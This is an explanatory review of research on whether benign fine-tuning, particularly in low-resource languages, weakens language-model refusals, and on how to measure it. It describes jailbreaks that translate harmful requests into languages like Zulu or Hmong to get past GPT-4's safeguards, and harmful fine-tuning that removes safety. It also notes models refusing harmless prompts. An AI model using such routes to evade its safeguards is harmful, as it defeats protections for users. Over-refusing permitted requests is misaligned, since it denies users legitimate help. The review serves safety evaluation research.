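# Does fine-tuning on low-resource languages or obscure domains erode safety behavior?

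## Safety training, fine-tuning and rare data

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Before releasing one, a company usually trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or bomb-making instructions. Users often then fine-tune the released model, which means training it further on their own data to make it better at a task or more fluent in a language. In 2023 researchers showed that fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Some fine-tuning data is also rare, meaning that the model's earlier training included little like it, such as Irish prose, code in a little-used programming language, or reports from a narrow medical specialty. Whether rare data weakens refusals more than ordinary data does is less settled.

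### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining on raw text. The network reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actual next token more probable. Most companies disclose little about this stage, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, discloses nearly everything about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model then trained on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and on 50 to 100 billion more to prepare it for long documents.

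A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers change that with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts paired with good answers, and they usually train the model on preferences next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

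Refusals enter training during these later stages, where they make up a modest share of the examples. In the recipe for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of the model, three safety datasets supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 supervised fine-tuning prompts, or about 5%, and roughly 10% of the DPO prompts. A DPO example for safety typically pairs a preferred refusal with a rejected answer. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes either taking the refusal from a curated collection that people wrote or using a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to make the model write its own. The Index developers favored the model's own refusals.

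Most public safety datasets are in English. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 (78.5%) were in English only and ten were in Chinese only. Companies may hold broader private datasets, but *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* describes a similar pattern among providers, whose safety work in other languages tends to come later, with translated data and fewer human raters. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages in safety research was growing.

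The reasons are mostly practical. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) points out that recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive, and that human red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) is rarely done at scale in low-resource languages, which have little digital text. Machine translation is cheaper but misses local references, such as the name of an extremist movement that only people in one country would recognize. A well-aligned model is also likely to refuse to translate harmful prompts for a safety dataset.

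### Fine-tuning, LoRA and continued pretraining

The safety-trained model, as it stands before a user fine-tunes it, is the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning of a starting model works in the same way as the developer's own supervised stage, with a smaller dataset and somebody else choosing the examples. Each example has a system prompt $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the starting model, training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the target answers most probable:

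$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

The sum includes only the $m$ examples in the new dataset. If none of them involves a harmful request, no term rewards the model for continuing to refuse one. The model will keep refusing only if the changes that improve its new answers happen not to affect its refusals.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Many users turn instead to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A layer of the network holds a matrix of weights $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and multiplies its input $x$ by that matrix. LoRA leaves $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ (size $d \times r$) and $A$ (size $r \times k$), whose product has the same shape as $W_0$. The layer's output becomes

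$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

The rank $r$ is small, often in single digits. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with $r=4$ adjusts 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning when training begins.

The factor $\alpha/r$ scales the learned addition. Hu and colleagues note that, with the usual optimizer, raising $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as raising the learning rate, the size of each training step. Two LoRA runs on identical data can therefore change a model by very different amounts. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used a high ratio of 8 for their main experiments and repeated some of them at 2. They found safety drift, a change in safety behavior in either direction, at both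 settings. Keeping the original weights fixed doesn't guarantee that safety behavior stays the same, because the next layer receives the sum of the old output and the new one.

Continued pretraining uses the same objective as pretraining, which is to predict every next token in raw text, without instructions or example answers. Engineers use it to teach a model a new language or field from books, web pages or articles, often with far more text than a supervised dataset contains. Both LoRA and full training work with either raw text or question-answer pairs, so knowing that a team "used LoRA" isn't enough to tell which kind of data it used.

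### What counts as rare

Harmless data, which many papers call benign, is training data that contains no harmful requests or harmful answers. Rare data is harmless data of a kind that was scarce in the model's earlier training. Whether data is rare therefore depends on the model, and outsiders usually can't measure it because few developers publish what they trained their models on.

For human languages, researchers use a scale from 0 to 5 from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The scale is based on the number of labeled datasets in two large catalogs and the number of Wikipedia pages, which serves as a measure of unlabeled text. English, Spanish and five other languages are at level 5. Korean and Russian are at level 4, Indonesian and Hebrew at 3, and Irish and Zulu at 2. Level 0 includes 2,191 languages with almost no digital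 text, 88% of those the team classified.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well-resourced a language is. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages with about 29 million and 18 million native speakers; the larger has 2 million Wikipedia articles and the smaller has 5,500. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) observes that Finnish has few speakers but is not low-resource. The scale dates from 2020 and counts catalogs and encyclopedia pages, so a language at level 2 may be well represented in one current model and nearly absent from another.

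Low-resource natural languages have the most obvious practical stakes, but results from them are the hardest to interpret because ordinary text and refusal examples are both scarce. Almost nobody deploys models in invented languages, but testing on one avoids some of this difficulty, since the model cannot have been trained on it before the experiment and the experimenter controls its vocabulary and grammar.

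Code in a little-used programming language such as Racket has rare syntax, but the instructions around it are usually in plain English. Specialist text, such as case law or pathology reports, generally has unfamiliar terms and subjects but is written in a language that is common in training data. Some specialist text is also close to topics that models learn to refuse, so a toxicology dataset might change refusals because it is rare or because it is about poisons.

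### What ordinary data already does

The underlying finding comes from *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through an online service. The training data was ordinary. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of English instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct consists of conversations about images. The team trained each model for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2.

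To measure safety, the team wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories in the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the top score rose in all five cases:

| Model | Harmless dataset | Before fine-tuning | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
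| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model has different starting figures because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the team used both before and after training. Deliberately training on harmful examples damaged safety far more. Ten such examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

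This measure is one version of the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Papers differ on what counts as an answer. Qi and colleagues count only the worst responses. Neuwinger and colleagues report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw unsafe compliance. Hawkins and colleagues use the scoring model from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts on 44 topics. Two models that score 15% in different papers may therefore not be equally safe. A low rate can also mislead, since a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish scores close to zero.

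Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the same experiments, concludes that most fine-tuning tends to remove safety guardrails. Two models and three harmless datasets are too few to support that conclusion. Hawkins and colleagues tested newer and mostly smaller models. After harmless fine-tuning, compliance rose sharply in Gemma-3-1B but fell in Qwen3-0.6B for nearly every training language, though they suspect that Qwen3-0.6B had simply become a worse model. The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety degraded after fine-tuning on harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in their effect on its weights.

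Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning weakens safety behavior either because being helpful conflicts with being harmless or because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill when it trains on something else. Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally made the loss of safety behavior worse, so a comparison between rare and ordinary data means little unless those settings match. Safety behavior was also consistently more vulnerable on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. The team guessed that the original safety data had covered some subjects better than others. If poor coverage makes refusals fragile on some subjects, it might also make them fragile in some languages.

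That is one reason to expect rare data to be worse. Another is that a model predicts unfamiliar text badly, and large errors tend to produce large changes in the weights. But rare data could just as well be less harmful, since training in Irish, for example, might mostly change how the model handles Irish and leave its English refusals intact. None of the datasets in the 2023 experiments was rare, so the results don't show whether rare data is more or less harmful. They do show that a loss of safety after fine-tuning on rare data is not, by itself, evidence that rarity caused it.

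### Two claims that sound alike

The claim that a model is less safe when someone writes to it in a rare language is separate from the claim that training a model on a rare language makes it less safe. People who worry about rare languages often confuse the two, but either could be true without the other. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) lists separate studies for each.

Researchers can test the claim about prompting without fine-tuning, by giving one model the same harmful requests in several languages and comparing the compliance rates. Neuwinger and colleagues did this with 200 requests in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of the English originals and with 13.7% of the translations on average, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). These results describe finished models and don't definitively predict what further training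 would do.

The claim about training needs a before and an after, and it also needs a twin: the same starting model, fine-tuned with the same settings on the same content in a common language. Write $C$ for the compliance rate on one fixed set of requests in one fixed language. The extra loss due to rarity is then

$$(C_{\text{rare}} - C_{\text{start}}) - (C_{\text{common}} - C_{\text{start}}) = C_{\text{rare}} - C_{\text{common}}$$

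Without a second copy of the model fine-tuned on the same examples in English, a team that fine-tunes a model on Irish and then finds it answering harmful requests in Irish cannot tell whether the cause was the Irish, the fine-tuning, or a weakness the model already had. Hawkins and colleagues came close to the comparison needed to test the claim about training. They translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Irish and Tagalog, fine-tuned six starting models on each version, and tested every resulting model in both English and its own training language. When two models fine-tuned from the same starting model are tested in the same language, the rate at which the starting model complied with harmful requests cancels out, although a researcher still needs it to know whether either model got worse. It does not cancel out in local evaluation,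 where each model is tested in its own training language, because the starting model may comply at different rates in different languages. Hawkins and colleagues found that their starting models usually complied less often in the other languages than in English.

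## Checking how safe the model is in a language before training on it

The more harmful requests a model already answers, the less safety fine-tuning can remove. If a model answers 80% of harmful requests in Hausa, further training can raise that rate by at most 20 points. The same model might answer 1% of those requests in English, where the rate could rise by up to 99 points. A team that measured only the change in Hausa would see little or none and might wrongly conclude that its data was safe. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore needs to know how often it answers harmful requests before training, both in the language of the new data and in every other language its users will write in.

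A low rate of compliance with harmful requests in Hausa before fine-tuning is hard to interpret. The model may recognize the requests and refuse them, or it may not understand Hausa well enough to answer. Fine-tuning on Hausa could raise the compliance rate in either case, by weakening the refusals or by teaching the model enough Hausa to answer requests it never learned to refuse in that language.

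### Why refusals may not extend to every language

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed a general explanation called mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so a model learns abilities that its safety training never covers. When a harmful request arrives in a form that the model learned only in pretraining, the model can follow the request but has not been trained to refuse it. Low-resource languages fit this description well, since web text includes at least a little of many languages and most public safety examples are in English.

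Wei and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and showed that it predicted which kinds of input would get past the safety training of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They also doubted that larger models would solve the problem. A larger model learns more from pretraining, so the mismatch may grow unless its developer widens the safety training too.

If the hypothesis is right, a model should be least safe in languages it knows moderately well, because it can understand a harmful request but its safety training has not carried over to those languages. In English, the model can answer such a request but has learned to refuse. In a language it has barely seen, it can't give a useful answer.

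### The 2023 measurements

Two 2023 studies established that the gap exists. The models they tested are long out of date, but later papers still quote the studies' figures, often without explaining what those figures count.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 520 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into 12 other languages. People labeled each response as an answer, a refusal or unclear. The last column below gives answers as a share of answers and refusals combined.

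| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, out of clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages. That is a reasonable measure of what a determined attacker could achieve, but it does not describe any single language. The four languages' individual rates averaged 35%. In the eight better-resourced languages, the rates ranged from 0.6% in Italian to 13.3% in Bengali.

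Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, paid more attention to translation. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The team sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. With plain requests and no added attempt to defeat the safeguards, the share of unsafe responses rose as resources fell:

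| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

These rates are much lower than those from the other study, but the two studies agree closely on Bengali. Both tested the same version of GPT-4 and found rates of 13.3% and 12.7%, despite using different requests and translation methods. Much of the overall gap probably comes from the choice of languages. Deng and colleagues counted Bengali as low-resource, alongside Swahili and Javanese, whereas Yong and colleagues classed it as mid-resource and reserved the low-resource label for languages such as Hmong and Guarani. An average for "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which languages it includes.

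### Harmful answers and irrelevant answers

In Hmong, GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, yet it complied about half as often as in Zulu. Most of the remaining responses were useless. GPT-4 often named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering, and sometimes it repeated phrases or misread a key word. The compliance rate alone would make Hmong look safer than Zulu, even though GPT-4 refused less often in Hmong.

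Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured these two failures separately. They sorted each response to a harmful request as harmful (an answer), harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant (nonsense, or a failure to recognize the instruction), and calculated two rates:

$$\text{harmful rate}=\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful}+\text{harmless}}\qquad\qquad \text{following rate}=1-\frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all}}$$

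The harmful rate excludes irrelevant responses from the denominator, so the model can't score lower by misunderstanding requests. The following rate measures how often the model understood the request, whether or not it complied.

For GPT-4, the harmful rate was between 0 and 2% in nine high-resource languages and between 25 and 38% in nine low-resource ones. The low-resource average was 30%, although the paper's introduction gives 35%. GPT-4's following rate fell from 98–100% in the high-resource languages to 65–82% in the low-resource ones. Multiplying the two rates gives the harmful share of all responses, which is what a simple compliance rate measures. For Igbo, that share is 38% of 72%, or about 27%, so a simple compliance rate would understate the harmful rate by more than a quarter.

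This matters for fine-tuning because training on a language usually improves a model's understanding of it. Suppose a team fine-tuned the 2023 GPT-4 on Guarani and halved its unclear responses, and the model answered and refused the newly understood requests in the same proportions as before. Its compliance rate would rise from 16% to 31%, and its refusal rate from 18% to 36%. The model would be more dangerous because it would give nearly twice as many harmful answers, but it would be no more likely to comply with a request it understood. A team that had recorded only the compliance rate would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had turned refusals into harmful answers, when the new harmful answers had replaced unclear responses.

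### Safety training that brought little gain

Shen and colleagues also tried to train a model to give the missing refusals. They started with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, and a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They translated the data into five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu) and trained on all ten together. They trained one model with supervised fine-tuning only and another with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model trained on the translated preferences. For comparison, they tested Meta's chat version of Llama-2, whose safety data Meta has not described in detail.

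| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Before safety training, the harmful rates in high-resource and low-resource languages differed by only 3 points. In every language, the base model complied with most of the harmful requests it could follow. Safety training widened the gap because it cut the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones. Supervised fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help in either group.

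Every language here received the same translated safety examples, but the low-resource languages still gained less. This complicates the simplest reading of mismatched generalization, which implies that a developer could fix the problem by adding safety examples in the neglected languages. The reward model may be part of the reason. It picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in the high-resource languages but only 49% of the time in the low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. Reinforcement learning from that reward model was therefore unlikely to teach the language model to refuse in a low-resource language such as Igbo.

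Shen and colleagues concluded that the underlying cause is a shortage of pretraining text in low-resource languages, but their most direct test supports this only weakly. They repeated the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama-2 further pretrained on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the 13-point gap between them did not shrink. Poor translation is another possible explanation, because the team used one machine translation system throughout, and its mistakes may have spoiled more of the training examples in Kamba than in Spanish. Llama-2 is also an old model, and a newer one that is better at Igbo might gain more from the same training.

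A simple compliance rate can make a model look safer than it is in low-resource languages. Multiplying the average harmful and following rates of Meta's chat model gives harmful answers to roughly 32% of all requests in high-resource languages such as Spanish and French, and 21% in low-resource ones such as Hausa and Igbo. The low-resource figure is lower because the model failed to follow 63% of those requests. When it did follow one, it was much more likely to give a harmful answer than in the high-resource languages.

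### Twelve South Asian languages

More recent work covers newer models and relies less on literal translation from English. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts on South Asian issues such as caste, religion, health rumors and politics. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Punjabi. Ten models responded to every version, and GPT-4o labeled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

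In the study's headline result, the labels agreed across all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. This test is very strict, because one different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each label independently matched the prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would agree for only about one prompt in eight. The figure also includes 125 harmless prompts and 45 deliberately ambiguous ones, and a response that moves from "safe" to "ambiguous" counts as much as one that moves from "refusal" to "unsafe." Some of the disagreement must come from GPT-4o's labeling. Its agreement with human reviewers on a sample of 3,000 responses was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and small labeling errors add up over 12 languages. A less strict figure from the same study may be more useful. For 63.3% of the prompts that counted as harmful in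 English, most of the labels were also harmful.

Differences between models were larger than most differences between languages. The share of unsafe responses, averaged over all 12 languages, was 1% for xAI's Grok-3, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21% for GPT-4o Mini, 46% for Mistral-7B and 50% for Qwen1.5-7B. A model can also be consistent across languages without being safe, as Qwen1.5's share of safe responses varied least because it was below 5% overall.

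The starting measurement should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, a fault known as over-refusal, so a high refusal rate on harmful Punjabi prompts would be poor evidence that it could tell the two apart. If fine-tuning on Punjabi then reduced its refusals, some of the change might be an improvement, which a test with only harmful requests would miss.

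### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examined both the internals and the output of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, native speakers corrected machine translations of a set of harmful English questions, then wrote localized versions with the same intent but local references and phrasing.

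The internal measurement compares averages. While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The team averaged these over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over harmless English prompts. The result, $r^{\text{en}}$, is an estimate of the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model will refuse. They calculated the same difference for each African language $\ell$ and asked how much of the English direction it contained:

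$$\text{retained component}=\frac{r^{\text{en}}\cdot r^{\ell}}{r^{\text{en}}\cdot r^{\text{en}}}\times 100\%$$

For Hausa, a value of 100% would mean that harmful Hausa prompts push the model as far along the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. The value was below 10% for nearly every model-language pair, and negative for several. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Swahili in Mistral was at about −7%, so a result for a language in one model may not hold in another. Literal and localized prompts gave similar values, which suggests that cultural phrasing was not the main obstacle.

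The team considered automatic graders unreliable in these languages, so instead of counting refusals, they added up the probability that each model gave to a list of standard refusal phrases in English and the local language. The total averaged about 1%. This does not mean the models complied 99% of the time, because a refusal in unusual words or in a third language would add nothing to the total, and neither would gibberish. The two measurements also differ on which language is worst off. Hausa retained almost none of the English direction in any of the three models, yet its refusal probability was the highest of the four languages, at nearly 4% against about 0.2% for the others.

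Native speakers who read the outputs found that the models often hadn't understood the prompts. Qwen 2.5 drifted into French, Wolof or Yoruba when prompted in Twi, and produced corrupted script in Amharic. AfriqueQwen, a variant for African languages, copied Twi prompts back and inserted Bible verses. But not every failure came from misunderstanding. In one case, Mistral understood a harmful request in Swahili and complied in fluent, grammatical Swahili.

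The study gives good reason to suspect that small open models already refuse little in these four languages, leaving fine-tuning little refusal behavior to erode, but it is weaker evidence about why. Oppong and colleagues call their results on the models' internals correlational. They also didn't test a better-resourced language such as French or Indonesian for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the English refusal direction such a language would have retained. They note that earlier work found a shared refusal direction across languages that safety training had covered.

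### What the wider literature agrees on

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies from a search of about 1,500 records. It finds that safety behavior learned in well-resourced languages often weakens in low-resource ones, and identifies uneven pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck. The review does not combine the results into a single rate, which would mean little because the studies differ so much in their models, requests and definitions of compliance. Its conclusion about pretraining is also less independent than it seems, because it draws partly on the Llama-2 experiments of Shen and colleagues. Several members of the review team also worked on the study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

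The review's criticism of translated tests matters when measuring a starting point, because a translated English test covers only the dangers its original writers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, responding in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A model could refuse every translated request about explosives and still make this mistake. The review also found that African languages have fewer safety tests than languages from other regions, so a team working in one of them may have to write its own.

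### How large the gap is now

The gap varies in size from model to model, and sometimes in direction. In the 60-language comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues, translating the requests made Olmo-3.1-32B more compliant and Llama-3.3-70B less so. Both are open models. For the strongest commercial models, the best evidence would be system cards, the testing reports that developers publish with their models.

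Developers mostly highlight safety figures for well-resourced languages. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84% on requests that break the company's rules, with minimal differences among Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. That suggests the safety gap among major languages has nearly closed, at least for direct requests. The subject of the request mattered far more than the language, since the model failed more than a quarter of the time on illegal and controlled substances. However, none of the seven languages is low-resource, so the result doesn't show how safely the model responds in Hausa or Irish.

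Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports somewhat more undesirable responses to single harmful requests than recent Claude models gave. Its summary does not break this result down by language. The card includes multilingual tests of the model's abilities, but high scores on those can't substitute for a refusal rate, because mismatched generalization implies that the risk lies with a model that is fluent in a language but has had no safety training in it.

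The same caution applies to guards, the classifier models that label content as safe or unsafe and often score safety tests. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports its guard models' scores on general knowledge questions in 14 languages, but warns that these scores do not directly measure how well the models classify content. A team that uses a guard to score a Hausa test needs a Hausa speaker to check some of the labels.

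Public results therefore don't establish how large the gap is for low-resource languages in the strongest current models. A team that plans to fine-tune on one of these languages will have to measure the model's behavior in it before training, and should test the values the model expresses as well as its refusals. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an Anthropic analysis in which Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi, the most deference in Arabic and the most caution in English. If a model seems warmer after fine-tuning on Hindi, the cause may be the language it is responding in rather than the training.

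## Designing a test that compares safety before and after

In the basic test, a team gives the starting model a fixed set of harmful requests, fine-tunes it, gives the new model the same requests and compares the two compliance rates. The hard part is ruling out other reasons for a change. The two models may have run under different settings, one training run may have turned out badly by chance, or the new model's writing style may affect how the guard scores its answers.

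*Lost in Refusal*, a November 2026 study by Aishwarya Nikkumbh, Mingyu Kang and Hannah Pham of Purdue University, gives an idea of how large these effects can be. The team fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese (1,800 rows in total). None of these is a low-resource language, so the study doesn't test whether fine-tuning on one does more damage. The same method would work for Irish or Hausa if the team could find people to read the answers.

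### Decide what to compare before training

If a team tests ten languages and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% even when safety has not changed in any of them. Teams can guard against this with preregistration, which means recording their predictions and statistical tests before they see the results.

Nikkumbh and colleagues registered three main predictions: that unsafe answers would increase more in Korean than in English, that a repair method would reduce the Korean increase, and that refusals would fall in Swahili, which was not in the training data. They had already seen the results of one training run, so they count only the two later runs as confirmation. They call every other analysis exploratory.

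To isolate the effect of rare data, a team must also plan for the twin model, fine-tuned in a common language. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, point out that training both models for the same number of epochs is an easy mistake when one dataset is larger, because the model with more data also takes more training steps. Any difference in safety might then come from the extra steps rather than the content.

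### Write harmful prompts in every language the model will serve

An English-only test would have missed the main result of the Tiny Aya study. After fine-tuning, the share of answers that the guard flagged rose by 12.7 percentage points in Korean but by only 0.9 in English, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Testing only the languages in the training data would also have missed an 11.7-point rise in Thai, which was not in that data.

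The team used 291 harmful requests from the set that Deng and colleagues built in 2023, each in English, Korean, Chinese and Swahili, which makes it possible to compare languages on the same content. With 291 prompts per language, one percentage point is about three answers, so the test can't reliably detect a change of a point or two.

Poor translations can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may not understand the request. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* reports that human translations drew more harmful responses than machine translations in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Hawkins and colleagues found that language models often refused to translate their harmful prompts, so they used Google Translate. Native speakers then checked all 440 prompts in each language and rewrote any whose meaning had changed.

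An accurately translated prompt may still fail as a safety test if the request isn't harmful where its readers live. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other government bodies tested two open models in ten languages. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copyright infringement involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

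### Add harmless prompts

Harmless prompts show whether a model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more likely to comply with any request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked models to fetch a web page for either a harmful or a harmless purpose. Four commercial models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. The rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both languages, so the models had not simply become more likely to fetch pages in general.

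Harmless prompts also test the guard. If it reacts only to harm, the share of harmless prompts whose answers it flags should barely change after fine-tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues used 250 prompts per language (249 in Swahili) from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. These prompts were the team's only automatic check on whether its guard was reacting to something other than harm.

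### Run both models under the same settings

Some settings change safety scores without any training. For example, many people compress a model's weights to 4 bits to save memory. When Nikkumbh and colleagues did this to their starting model with one common method, the flagged rate in English rose by 5.5 points. A team that compressed only the fine-tuned model before testing might wrongly blame the training data for such a rise.

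A limit on answer length can have a similar effect. The team first limited answers to 256 tokens. In the one training run for which the team gives both figures, this truncated 34% of the starting model's Korean answers and 8% of the fine-tuned model's. A guard can't flag harmful instructions that were cut off, so the limit might have hidden more harm before training than after. It made little difference in this case, because the Korean rise was 13.2 points instead of 12.7 when the team regenerated the truncated answers with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

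Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, also affects the results. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed at least once. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. The paper recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

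Testing only at temperature zero takes less compute but may not reflect how people use the model. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models complied with more harmful requests on average at 0.7 than at zero, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference. They recommend testing at every setting users can choose.

### Train more than once

Two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in safety if they use different random seeds, which determine the order of the training examples, among other things. Fraser and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca. They used Qi and colleagues' versions of the datasets, which leave out safety-related questions, and took a random subset of Alpaca so that each dataset had 14,624 examples. They trained each combination of model and dataset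 with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs.

Fine-tuning increased compliance with harmful requests in every combination, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A team that fine-tuned a model once on each of two datasets could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the data. Results from repeated tests of the same model also varied more after fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model needs more repeats than the starting model.

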